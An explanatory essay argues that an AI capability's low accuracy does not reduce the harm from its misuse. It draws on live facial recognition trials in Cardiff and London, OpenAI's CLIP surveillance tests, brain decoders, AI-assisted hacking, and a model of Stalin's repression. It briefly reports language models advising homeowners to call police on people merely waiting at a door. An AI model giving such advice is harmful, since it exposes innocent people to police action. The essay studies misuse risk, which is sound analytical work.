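# When the low accuracy of an AI capability does not reduce the harm from its misuse

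## Accuracy, error rates and base rates

Police forces, border agencies and security services use artificial intelligence to pick out people, such as someone in a crowd who resembles a photograph of a wanted man, a traveller with a suspicious record, or a resident whom a model rates as likely to offend. All of these tools make mistakes, and some make a great many. How far the mistakes limit the harm from misuse depends largely on the deployer, meaning the person or body that uses a tool on others, as distinct from the developer who built it. It also depends on which kind of mistake is being counted. People who assess the risks of AI sometimes treat mistakes as a safety margin, reasoning that a capability which is usually wrong cannot do much damage in the hands of someone who means harm, but "usually wrong" can refer to several quantities, and the same tool can do well on one and badly on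 another.

### Two kinds of mistake and one dial

A tool may scan a population for certain people, called targets, and flag those it identifies. The base rate is the targets' share of the population. A false positive is a flag on a non-target, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the tool flags. A false negative is a target that the tool misses. Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets. Accuracy is the share of all people, flagged or not, whom the tool classifies correctly, so every non-target left unflagged raises it. This makes accuracy a poor guide when targets are rare. If there are ten targets in a million people, a tool that never flags anyone is 99.999% accurate.

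Most such tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the tool flags a person. Lowering the threshold catches more targets and also flags more bystanders.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows the size of the trade-off. The British laboratory tested software that compares faces on a live camera feed with a watchlist, a stored set of photographs of people the police want to find. It used video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among the ordinary crowd. To measure hits, it put the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist with about 180,000 custody images. To measure false alerts, it ran the same video without the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, so any match was a mistake.

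| Threshold | Passes correctly matched | Passes wrongly matched | False alerts in about 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

Going from 45 to 63 got rid of all 48 false alerts and raised the share of missed targets from about 6% to about 17%. (Zero in 4,000 passes is of course not the same as never.)

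The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. Each extra photograph gives a stranger one more chance to resemble someone on the list, so the laboratory expects false alerts to rise in proportion to its length while the hit rate stays roughly the same. At threshold 55, that means about one false alert per 5,700 passes with 18,000 photographs, and one per 57,000 with 1,800. Because the deployer controls both the threshold and the length of the watchlist, a published error rate describes only one configuration of a tool, and other users may choose different settings.

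The error rate for some groups can also be much higher than the average. At a threshold of 40, the software wrongly matched 2.9% of passes overall, but about 10% of passes by black women and 0.3% of passes by white people. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, but only three volunteers had any false alerts at that setting, which is too few to detect a difference.

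### One million people, ten targets

When targets are rare, precision falls further than most people expect. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay on surveillance under dictatorships, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If the 99% applies to both groups, the system flags 99% of the threats and 1% of everyone else.

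The system flags an average of 9.9 of the ten targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. The deployer gets a list of about 10,010 names, about ten of them correct. Precision is therefore 9.9 divided by 10,009.8, or about 0.1%.

Now keep the tool exactly as it is and make targets common, at 1% of the population.

| | Ten targets in a million | 10,000 targets in a million |
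|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.001% | 1% |
| Targets flagged | about 10 | 9,900 |
| Non-targets flagged | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Precision | about 0.1% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *h* for the share of targets flagged and *f* for the false-positive rate, is

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The effect of the base rate is easier to see in odds. The odds that a flagged person is a target equal the odds before the scan multiplied by *h*/*f*. For this tool *h*/*f* is 99, so a flag is strong evidence by most standards. It turns odds of 1 to 99 into an even chance, but it turns odds of 1 to 99,999 into only about 1 to 1,010, so nearly all flags are still wrong. As a rule of thumb, when targets are rare, most flags are wrong unless the false-positive rate is lower than the base rate. With ten targets in a million people, the tool could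 wrongly flag no more than about one non-target in 100,000 if at least half of its flags were to be right.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a limit on what dictators can do with AI, since false alarms overwhelm the officials who have to investigate them. The arithmetic alone can't show whether they are right, because it gives only the length of the list, not what anyone does with it.

### Cardiff, June 2017

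South Wales Police ran into the same problem when it first tried live face matching, at the Champions League football final in Cardiff. Fortune (2018) reports that the system produced 2,470 possible matches, of which 173 were correct, and credits Wired with obtaining the figures through a freedom-of-information request. The BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* reports the 2,297 wrong matches, citing data on the force's website. That is 93% of the possible matches, though headlines gave it as 92%.

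The count is less certain than those figures suggest. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018), an independent study from Cardiff University, found 2,632 alerts over the four days, of which the officers and staff operating the system had confirmed 78, or 3%. Police data in *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales been good value for money?* (Peskett, 2025) give the same total but list 2,554 incorrect alerts and 173 correct ones, which add up to more than 2,632. The 2,554 equals the total minus the 78 confirmed alerts, so the force's later table seems to count every unconfirmed alert as wrong. The operators' logs also had many gaps. Precision was roughly 3% to 7%, and nobody is likely to establish it more exactly.

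A "confirmed" match meant only that an operator thought two pictures showed the same person. At three rugby internationals in early 2018, operators marked 22 alerts as true. Officers stopped and arrested five of those people. They stopped another seven and found that the match was false.

The 92% in the headlines is the share of alerts that were wrong, but readers could also easily mistake it for the false-positive rate. Calculating that rate requires the number of faces the system compared, which the force had no means of counting in June 2017. The BBC reported that about 170,000 people were in Cardiff that day. If each had passed a camera exactly once, an invented but not unreasonable assumption, the system would have wrongly flagged about 1.4% of them. It would then have been right about more than 98% of the crowd, even though more than nine in ten of its alerts were wrong.

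Part of the problem was fixable. Davies and colleagues blame the supplier's recommended threshold of 0.55 and poor photographs. Just 15 people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, and 13 of their photographs were taken outside a custody suite. The force raised the threshold to 0.60 for its next event, a small Elvis festival, and got 18 alerts, 11 of them correct. It decided this was too few alerts, so it lowered the threshold to 0.57 for a boxing match and later raised it to 0.59. By the 2018 rugby matches, when the force also had better photographs and newer software, operators judged 46% of alerts correct. Such records don't include wanted people who walked past unnoticed, so it is unknown how many more the stricter settings missed.

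### What live systems do now

Live facial recognition performs much better today than it did in Cardiff. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and had ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. Its deployments led to 962 arrests that year. If each arrest began with a correct alert, precision was about 99% or better. South Wales Police's incorrect alerts had dropped to zero by 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025), which gives the force's current threshold as 0.64.

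*Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (Friedrich, Antes and colleagues, 2020) reports that a German Federal Police pilot at Berlin's Südkreuz station wrongly flagged one passer-by in 294 in the better of its two phases. London's figure is about one in 300,000. The watchlists and settings surely differed, so the thousandfold gap is not a precise measure of progress, but it would still be large after any plausible correction.

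The base rate still matters, as two recent London trials illustrate. In Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts for six months, over 470,000 people walked past, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police counts more than 170 arrests, and Statewatch quotes the force as reporting one false alert. The British Transport Police tried the same kind of system at London railway stations. After 330,000 faces, it had produced no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the trial later reached more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with still one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

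The two false-positive rates are nearly the same. Precision was above 99% in Croydon, but it was zero on the railway as of the June count. Either few people on the railway watchlist came through the stations or the system missed those who did, and the published totals do not show which.

Face matching is also an easy case, because an officer can ask for identification and find out in a minute whether the match was right. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is fairly good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a picture, but bad at sifting millions of ordinary citizens for "risky" ones when the state has no prior grounds to suspect anyone. For some tools, it is doubtful that there is any fact to get right. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) compares physiognomy with software that claims to read criminality or political leanings from a face,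 and argues that impressive-looking metrics help to sell such software. The low error rates from London are no reason to trust tools like these.

### Three questions behind one figure

An accuracy figure measures, at best, how often a tool is right. It does not measure how useful the tool is to its deployer or how it affects the people it scans, and in South Wales accuracy was a poor guide to both.

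The Champions League deployment produced one arrest in four days and thousands of wrong alerts, which left operators bored and frustrated. When Davies and colleagues surveyed them afterwards, all 31 who replied still felt confident or very confident about using the system again. The chief constable told the BBC that the force was getting "some great results" from the technology. These reactions are reasonable, because a tool that cuts a huge crowd down to 2,632 faces can be worth having for its deployer even if nearly all of them are wrong, provided that operators can dismiss a wrong one at a glance. The railway trial made almost no errors but, judging by arrests, was worth very little.

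Interventions did not fall with the number of incorrect alerts either. In the data Peskett reports, officers intervened on only five of the 2,554 incorrect alerts from the final. The 88 incorrect alerts in 2018 led to 21 interventions, and the 59 in 2019 also led to 21. Incorrect alerts therefore fell by more than nine-tenths while interventions on them rose about fourfold, although the comparison is rough because the first figures cover a single event and the others whole years. What Davies and colleagues saw in the vans offers a likely explanation. At the final, operators dismissed a stream of low-scoring matches, but after the force raised the threshold, they could see clear similarities between the faces. Some of the remaining mistakes were presumably convincing. The rate has since come down as well, and the force reports no interventions on incorrect alerts in the past five years.

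How much a false alert harms the person it flags varies just as widely. Of the ten people in London's 2025 count, the Metropolitan Police did not stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. Eight of the ten were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, an imbalance that the force calls statistically insignificant in so small a sample. A false alert can also affect a second person, whom the counts leave out. The National Physical Laboratory points out that it may log someone on the watchlist as having been somewhere they never were.

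Correct alerts also have effects, which error rates don't measure. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, where the Metropolitan Police used live face matching, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 were stopped because of a correct match, but officers found no breach.

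## The argument that an unreliable capability carries little misuse risk

The argument from unreliability is that a capability that often errs would do little harm if misused. This is plausible for a tool like a lock pick, since a burglar gains nothing from one that snaps in the lock. It applies less well to surveillance tools, because police can still act on a wrong output and go to someone's home.

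### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises about the misuser, meaning whoever uses the capability to do harm:

1. The misuser wants correct outputs.
2. The misuser pays for wrong ones.
3. Harm comes only from correct outputs.
4. The misuser knows the error rate and acts on it.

The argument supports its conclusion in two separate ways. The first is deterrence. Misusers will avoid an unreliable tool if they want correct outputs, lose something from wrong ones and know how common wrong ones are. The second is dilution. If only correct outputs do harm, even misusers who use the tool will do little harm, because few of its outputs are correct. Either can fail while the other holds. A police chief who buys a useless gadget because he believes it works has not been deterred, but if its wrong outputs were harmless, he would have wasted only money.

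If someone misusing an AI system has already decided whom to arrest and wants an output to cite as a pretext, a wrong output works as well as a correct one.

The misuser also doesn't always bear the consequences of mistakes. If a border agency turns back the wrong traveller, the traveller misses the flight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a similar imbalance in hacking. Defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools that nobody can certify as reliable, while attackers face no such constraint.

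A wrong output can do harm when someone acts on it, contrary to the premise that only correct outputs do. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed three language models frames from 928 videos recorded by Amazon's home security cameras. Human annotators had seen no crime in 563 of the videos, most of which just showed someone coming to the door and waiting or leaving. The researchers asked each model, three times per video, whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether the homeowner should call the police. Google's Gemini 1.0 never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police in 1,284 of 2,784 answers, or 46%. Those models are long out of date, but anyone who followed such advice would have called the police on people who were just waiting at a door.

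Sellers have reasons to hide a system's error rate. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites Amazon, whose sales material misrepresented how police could use its face-matching software. It also cites surveys of AI researchers which suggest that people often take predictions at face value, with little understanding of the uncertainty. Even a deployer who knows the error rate may keep using the system, as the South Wales operators did after the Champions League final.

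### What the argument leaves out

A formula makes it easier to see what the argument counts. Suppose a deployer scans *N* people, of whom a share *b* are targets. The tool catches a share *s* of the targets and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. Let *hT* be the average harm from a correct flag and *hF* the average harm from a wrong one. Finally, let *C* be the total harm to people whom the tool never flags, such as those who stay away from a lawful protest because they fear the cameras. The total harm is

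*H* = *N*[*b*·*s*·*hT* + (1 − *b*)·*f*·*hF*] + *C*.

The argument from unreliability counts only *N*·*b*·*s*·*hT*, the harm from correct flags. That harm doesn't shrink when a tool flags too many bystanders, because it doesn't depend on *f*. A tool can be wrong in 99.9% of its flags and still catch nearly all of its targets. Unreliability therefore reduces this harm only when the tool misses targets, and "often wrong" may instead mean that it flags many bystanders.

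Suppose a dictatorship uses the tool from the earlier example to find the organisers of an opposition movement. The tool scans a million people, ten of whom are organisers, and flags 99% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else. The harm can be measured in days of detention. An organiser who is flagged spends 1,000 days in prison. A bystander who is flagged spends two days in a cell before the police release him. The roughly 990,000 people who are never flagged become warier about whom they meet, which counts as a hundredth of a day for each of them. All three values are invented, and the last is little more than a placeholder.

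| | From correct flags | From wrong flags | To people never flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool as described | 9,900 | 20,000 | 9,900 | 39,800 |
| One-tenth as many wrong flags | 9,900 | 2,000 | 9,990 | 21,890 |
| Half as many targets caught | 4,950 | 20,000 | 9,900 | 34,850 |

The argument covers 9,900 of the 39,800 days, about a quarter. The other rows show why lower accuracy does not imply less harm. The harm falls by 45% if the tool makes 90% fewer wrong flags, which makes it more accurate, and by about 12% if it misses half the targets, which makes it less accurate.

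Wrong flags do more total harm than correct ones when *hF*/*hT*, the harm from one wrong flag relative to one correct flag, is greater than *bs*/((1 − *b*)*f*), the odds that a flag is correct. Here those odds are about 1 to 1,010. If a correct flag means 1,000 days in prison, wrong flags do more total harm once each one makes a bystander lose about a day.

Mistakes add much less to the total harm when officers can clear them up on the spot. In the year to September 2025, London had 962 arrests and ten false alerts, which took up at most half an hour of the flagged people's time in total. Leaving out the false alerts would hardly change the total harm, at least when measured in time.

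The formula also treats *N* as fixed, although errors may affect it. If errors deter a deployer from using the tool, *N* falls to zero because the deployer scans nobody. The two harm values also depend on what the deployer believes. A ruler who thinks the tool is infallible will punish a flagged bystander as if he were an organiser, which raises *hF* to the level of *hT*.

### OpenAI's image model in 2021

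Risk assessments seldom state the argument this directly. The surveillance section of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's CLIP model, comes close. CLIP matches images to written descriptions, and users can choose any labels they want without training it on examples of each.

The researchers tested CLIP on 515 images from 12 surveillance video sequences. With at least six captions to choose from, it picked the right one 91.8% of the time. They then added a caption that was nearly right, such as one describing a parking lot with a red car when the car was white. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added caption for 40.7% of the images. On small details, such as whether a person was standing in the corner, it did about as well as chance.

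In another test, CLIP named celebrities in photographs using only what it had learned from its general training data. It was right 59.2% of the time with 100 names to choose from, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. Saying that it was wrong more often than right with 2,000 names is true but rather misleading, because a random guess would be right only 0.05% of the time.

The researchers judged CLIP's "comparative appeal" for surveillance to be "low", mostly because better tools already existed for popular tasks such as face recognition. Without that reason, the quotation sounds like the argument from unreliability. Their comparison is sounder than an inference from the error rate alone, because a misuser who has a better tool has no reason to use a worse one. But it applies only to tasks for which a better tool exists. The researchers also warned that CLIP could make niche kinds of surveillance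 possible where nobody had built a dedicated tool, and that it could lower the skill needed to build one.

The surveillance section contains no estimate of *hF*. It covers CLIP's accuracy and its appeal to users, but not what might happen to a person it misclassified. The same paper's bias tests provided relevant evidence. The researchers had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces using labels that included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". It put 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female faces into these crime-related classes. All these labels were unfounded, because a face does not show whether someone has committed a crime.

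The deployer's choice of labels also had a large effect. CLIP put 35.0% of images of children aged three to nine into either a crime-related or a non-human class. When the researchers added the label "child", the share dropped to 4.3%. A follow-up study, *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), argued that a "better" model should mean more than a more accurate one, and that developers should also consider who uses the model and where.

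### Brain scans and faces

In May 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turns brain scans into text. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The team trained a separate decoder for each person and tested it on new stories. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The output is impressively close in meaning, although nearly every word is wrong. Fauzia, in *Neuroscientists Trained An AI To Read Our Minds*, gives the word-for-word error rate as 92% to 94%, which would suggest gibberish without the example.

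The Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, published two reactions to the study. Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh noted that the study had only three participants, that each needed 16 hours of scanning, and that the output was still "not always accurate". Spires-Jones concluded that there was probably "a very long way to go before we need to worry" about scanners that detect thoughts. This is close to the argument from unreliability, but it addresses only that narrow worry, and Spires-Jones may well be right about it. Rainer Goebel of Maastricht University was reassured instead because the decoder needs many hours of willing cooperation, so nobody could use it on a person in secret. That limit would remain even if the decoder made no mistakes.

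The team's own tests support Goebel. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and participants could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. But according to Fauzia, Tang warned that people could misuse a decoder even if it was inaccurate, and gave the polygraph as an example.

The comparison with the polygraph is a good one. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* points out that some government agencies regularly screen their employees with polygraphs despite the machines' low reliability, while American courts very rarely admit the results. The agencies keep using polygraphs even though their weakness is public knowledge. An applicant who fails the test by mistake loses the job, even if a court would reject the result. Similarly, an interrogator who only wants a page of text to confront a prisoner with would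 not need the prisoner's cooperation if the decoder still printed fluent sentences without it. It probably would, because it relies on a language model to propose the words.

In *Promises but Also Perils*, Lavazza (2026) makes a similar point about brain implants that restore speech. Lavazza accepts that present devices cannot secretly read anyone's thoughts, but argues that a better accuracy figure would not settle the matter. Even an imperfect guess at what someone is thinking is intrusive, and more so if others treat it as reliable.

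The dispute over Wang and Kosinski's study on inferring sexual orientation from photographs of faces raises the same issue in a harsher form. If such software works, it threatens people who have good reasons to keep their orientation private. Critics object to the inference itself. Sublime, who considers this software pseudoscience too, disputes the meaning researchers attach to the correlations neural networks find, but does not deny that the correlations are real. A correlation between photographs and orientation does not show that the face itself reveals orientation.

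Sublime calls the method pseudoscience but also warns that in countries with weak regulation, tools that claim to read such traits could easily lead to systematic surveillance of minorities and discrimination against them. The formula shows why these positions are consistent. Where the state or the neighbours punish homosexuality, a man whom the software wrongly labels gay may suffer just as much as one whom it labels correctly, and he has no identity card that would prove the mistake. If *hF* equals *hT*, the harm to flagged people is that value times the number of flags, regardless of precision. A list of 1,000 names then does the same damage whether 900 of them are correct or 100. The scientific dispute is worth having, but an assessor could not use its outcome to judge how dangerous the list is.

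### Reliability in current reports and company frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has a section on reliability under malfunctions, with examples such as invented legal citations and misleading medical advice. The sections on malicious use treat unreliability mainly as a limit on attackers. A police force that knowingly relies on a tool that is usually wrong is hard to classify under this scheme, because it uses the tool deliberately and expects the errors.

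On hacking, the report carefully limits its argument from unreliability to fully autonomous attacks. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, when nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help. The report attributes this to models failing to get reliably through long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. But in November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion and stepped in only for critical decisions. When a person can rescue a stuck model, many of its errors do little to hinder the attack. The report accordingly warns that tests can understate the danger when a model fails at something a human could easily have handled. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group,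 made much the same objection in a statement quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, saying that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk".

A reassuring failure rate can also go out of date within months. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

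The leading developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can achieve when it works. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines "High" capability in hacking as the ability to produce working attacks on well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex intrusions. A model that fails too often to be useful would not meet this definition. When the evidence is unclear, however, the companies have tended to assume the worse case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report states that the company had no definitive proof that the model reached the threshold but applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. Anthropic gave the same reason when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with weapons, and Google DeepMind added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning. OpenAI has since applied its framework to the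 hacking abilities of a later model, Astra.

It would be unfair to accuse these companies of dismissing a capability because it is unproven, but the way they define harm makes the harm from errors easier to overlook. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework remained the foundation of the company's approach as of May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). Jailing ten thousand innocent people for two days each would presumably not meet that definition. The framework says OpenAI's safeguards also cover many lesser harms, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes election interference among its risks. But a threshold set at catastrophe is better suited to capabilities that must succeed to do damage than to wrong flags, which harm people one at a time.

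### Where the argument holds, and its limit

The argument from unreliability is right for some capabilities, because their failed outputs harm only the misuser. If a saboteur's device fails, the person he targeted is unharmed, and the saboteur has lost money, time and perhaps his freedom. In the formula, *hF* is zero and *C* may be close to zero, so correct outputs cause most of the harm.

Deterrence works here too. Suppose an attempt at misuse succeeds with probability *p*, and the misuser gains *V* if it succeeds and loses *K* if it fails. The attempt is worth making only if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*. With a 1% chance of success, the loss from failure must be less than 1/99 of the gain from success, and few people would risk a long prison sentence on those terms.

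But if failure costs almost nothing, the misuser can just try again. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. In general, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt, so a method that works once in a thousand tries needs about 3,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that hackers can make attempts on a massive scale, so even a low success rate can be profitable, and increasingly so as models become cheaper to run. OpenAI has also warned that models that can work alone for longer make brute-force attacks possible, according to Axios.

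The 95% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time for the same reason. Suppose a method has a 2% chance of success per attempt against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is only about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above that.

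Each attempt may also risk exposing the attacker. If an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a separate 1% chance of getting him caught, he is as likely to be caught first as to succeed first, no matter how many attempts he is willing to make. Even when defenders can't make an attack less likely to work, they can make failure riskier for the attacker.

The misuser also has to be able to recognise a success. An intruder knows whether he has got in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated protein designs often fail but that researchers can test them much faster than they could design new ones by hand, so the tools still speed up the work. An interrogator with 300 decoded thoughts, three of them accurate, has no such test. A police force with a list of predicted offenders cannot tell which predictions are right until it has waited to see what those people do. With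 tools like these, more attempts produce more output but do not show which of it is true.

Repeated scans also give each innocent person more chances to be flagged. A commuter who passes a camera 300 times a year, at a false-positive rate of 1% per pass, has a 95% chance of at least one false alert if the errors are independent. At the rate that London's police reported for 2025, about one in 300,000, the chance is about 0.1%. But face-matching errors are unlikely to be independent, because the camera scans the same face each time. Most people would then never trigger an alert, while the few who resemble someone on the watchlist could trigger one repeatedly.

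## Why a ruler may act on information known to be poor

A person may use an unreliable tool even if they want correct outputs, lose something when the outputs are wrong and know the error rate. They may also do more harm with it than with an accurate one. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) models such a person, a dictator who eliminates suspected enemies by killing, imprisoning or exiling them, and compares the model with records from the archives of Stalin's secret police. The published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not his enemies.

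### How many people the ruler eliminates

In the model, a share α of the population are enemies, who would overthrow the ruler if they could. Everyone else is passive. A revolt succeeds if the share of people who join it exceeds θ. A ruler with firm control of the army and the police has a high θ, so he can tolerate many enemies. A ruler has no reason to eliminate anyone unless α exceeds θ, in which case he has to reduce α.

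He knows how many enemies there are but not who they are, because enemies hide their views. The secret police label every citizen as an enemy or as passive, and each label is right with probability ρ, for enemies and passive citizens alike. That makes ρ both the accuracy of the labels and the share of enemies they catch, while the false-positive rate is 1 − ρ. With α as the base rate, the earlier formula for precision becomes

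*P* = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)).

Suppose the ruler eliminates a share *m* of the population, all of them people whom the police labelled enemies. He removes *Pm* enemies, which leaves α − *Pm* enemies among 1 − *m* survivors. He is safe once

(α − *Pm*) / (1 − *m*) = θ,

and solving for *m* gives

*m* = (α − θ) / (*P* − θ).

The number of people a ruler has to eliminate is the number of real enemies he has to remove divided by the precision of the labels, which is the share of people labelled enemies who really are enemies. Less precise labels therefore mean more victims.

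Take a population of one million in which 10% are enemies and the safe level is 5%.

| Accuracy of labels (ρ) | Precision | Labelled enemies | Eliminated | Eliminated who were not enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100,000 | 52,600 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 68% | 140,000 | 79,500 | 25,600 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 260,000 | 194,000 | 134,300 |

When accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, the ruler eliminates about five times as many people who are not his enemies. The number of real enemies he eliminates rises only slightly, from about 54,000 to about 60,000, and he is equally safe in both cases. At 80%, he eliminates almost twice as many people as he has enemies, yet still misses about 40,000 enemies.

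This ruler meets most of the conditions that the argument from unreliability sets, but his wrong labels kill people too.

Labels can be too inaccurate for the ruler to use. At ρ = 0.6 the formula gives about 538,000 eliminations, but the police have labelled only 420,000 people as enemies. Eliminating all of them would leave enemies at 6.9% of the survivors, and killing some of the remaining people at random would not lower that share. In this example, a ruler whose labels are less than about 68% accurate can't reach safety by this method. The working paper doesn't impose this limit, which matters for its conclusion because poor information increases the killing only while it is still good enough to serve the ruler's purpose.

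### Stalin's quotas

The secret police planned Stalin's campaigns with numerical quotas, much as Soviet ministries planned production, and the archives record both the quotas and the results. Gregory and colleagues examine three campaigns. The first, from 1930, targeted kulaks (wealthier peasants) and others who might resist collective farming. The "mass operations" of 1937–38 were the core of the Great Terror and could reach almost any citizen. The "national operations", which began in 1937, targeted minorities such as Poles and Germans.

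| Campaign | Initial quota | Executed or imprisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Kulaks, early 1930 | 60,000 | 65,000 |
| Mass operations, 1937–38 | 269,000 | 672,000 or 767,000 |
| National operations, 1937–38 | none | 344,000 |

(The working paper gives two totals for the mass operations without reconciling them. The table also leaves out the kulak families whom the police deported.)

Moscow refused regional requests for higher quotas in 1930, but in 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the secret police, invited such requests, and many regions made them.

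Gregory and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the quality of information. Officials could recognise a kulak by his land, livestock and hired workers. The categories used in 1937, such as "socially dangerous elements", were far vaguer, and the police filled them with people who had been denounced or named under torture. Some officers picked victims who had large apartments. The police had much more data by then, including reports from some 500,000 informants, but it did not make the labels more accurate.

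The authorities also took mistakes more seriously in 1930 than in 1937–38. In February 1930 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, warned officials against treating middle peasants as kulaks. The secret police examined complaints from peasants who said they were too poor to be kulaks, and even checked their tax documents. The Politburo's stated worry was that such mistakes would make it harder to collectivise agriculture, so mercy was probably not the motive. In 1937–38 relatives of arrested people sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month, but nobody set up a commission to look into them.

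Stalin gave a figure for the errors he would accept, but sources differ on what he said. In a published collection of documents, he tells citizents to report anything wrong at work, because reports are useful even if only 5% are right. The police could in principle check such reports before acting. In the historian Jörg Baberowski's version, the goal is achieved even if only 5% of the people killed are real enemies, which means accepting 19 wrongful deaths for each real enemy killed. Even this version makes some sense under the model, because eliminating a group lowers the share of enemies in the population whenever enemies are more common inside the group than in the population as a whole. If 4% of the population are enemies, eliminating a group that is 5% enemies would lower that share.

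Conviction rates fit the model less well. In a variant of the model, the police arrest people at random and convict those they label enemies. Less accurate labels then raise the share of arrested people who are convicted, because most people are not enemies and more of them get the wrong label. The share did rise, from about a third in 1930 to 85% in 1937. But the model assumes that labels are right more than half the time and that enemies are a minority, so the share can never exceed 50%. A simpler explanation for the 85% is that the tribunals of 1937 had instructions to approve the recommended sentence without trying the case.

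The other piece of evidence comes from the city and region of Perm, where the secret police arrested 4,142 people in the German operation, of whom only 390 (about 9%) were later shown to be German. Gregory and colleagues report these figures in a footnote, but they describe the labels in the national operations as nearly perfect, because internal passports recorded nationality, and suggest that this is why those operations needed no quotas. Perm may have been exceptional, but its figures are hard to reconcile with nearly perfect labels.

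Even a correct label in these operations showed only that someone was German. The paper's model uses Stalin's own definition of an enemy, so it counts a German engineer who had never thought of harming the regime as a correct elimination. According to the paper, few of Stalin's victims are likely to have posed even a future threat. The model's count of wrongful eliminations is therefore much lower than an ordinary count of innocent people would be.

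Three campaigns in one country illustrate the model but cannot test it statistically, as the paper on these campaigns acknowledges. Sonin (2008), in *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*, likewise claims only that the model is consistent with the facts. The model would also have been hard to contradict with these facts. Stalin controlled the party and the police more firmly in 1937 than in 1930, which under the model should have reduced the killing. The paper on the campaigns argues that he saw more enemies and had worse information, and that this outweighed his greater security, but elsewhere it lists 1937 as a period when he felt insecure. Without independent measures of his security, the number of enemies he saw, and the quality of his information, the model could be made to fit almost any number of victims.

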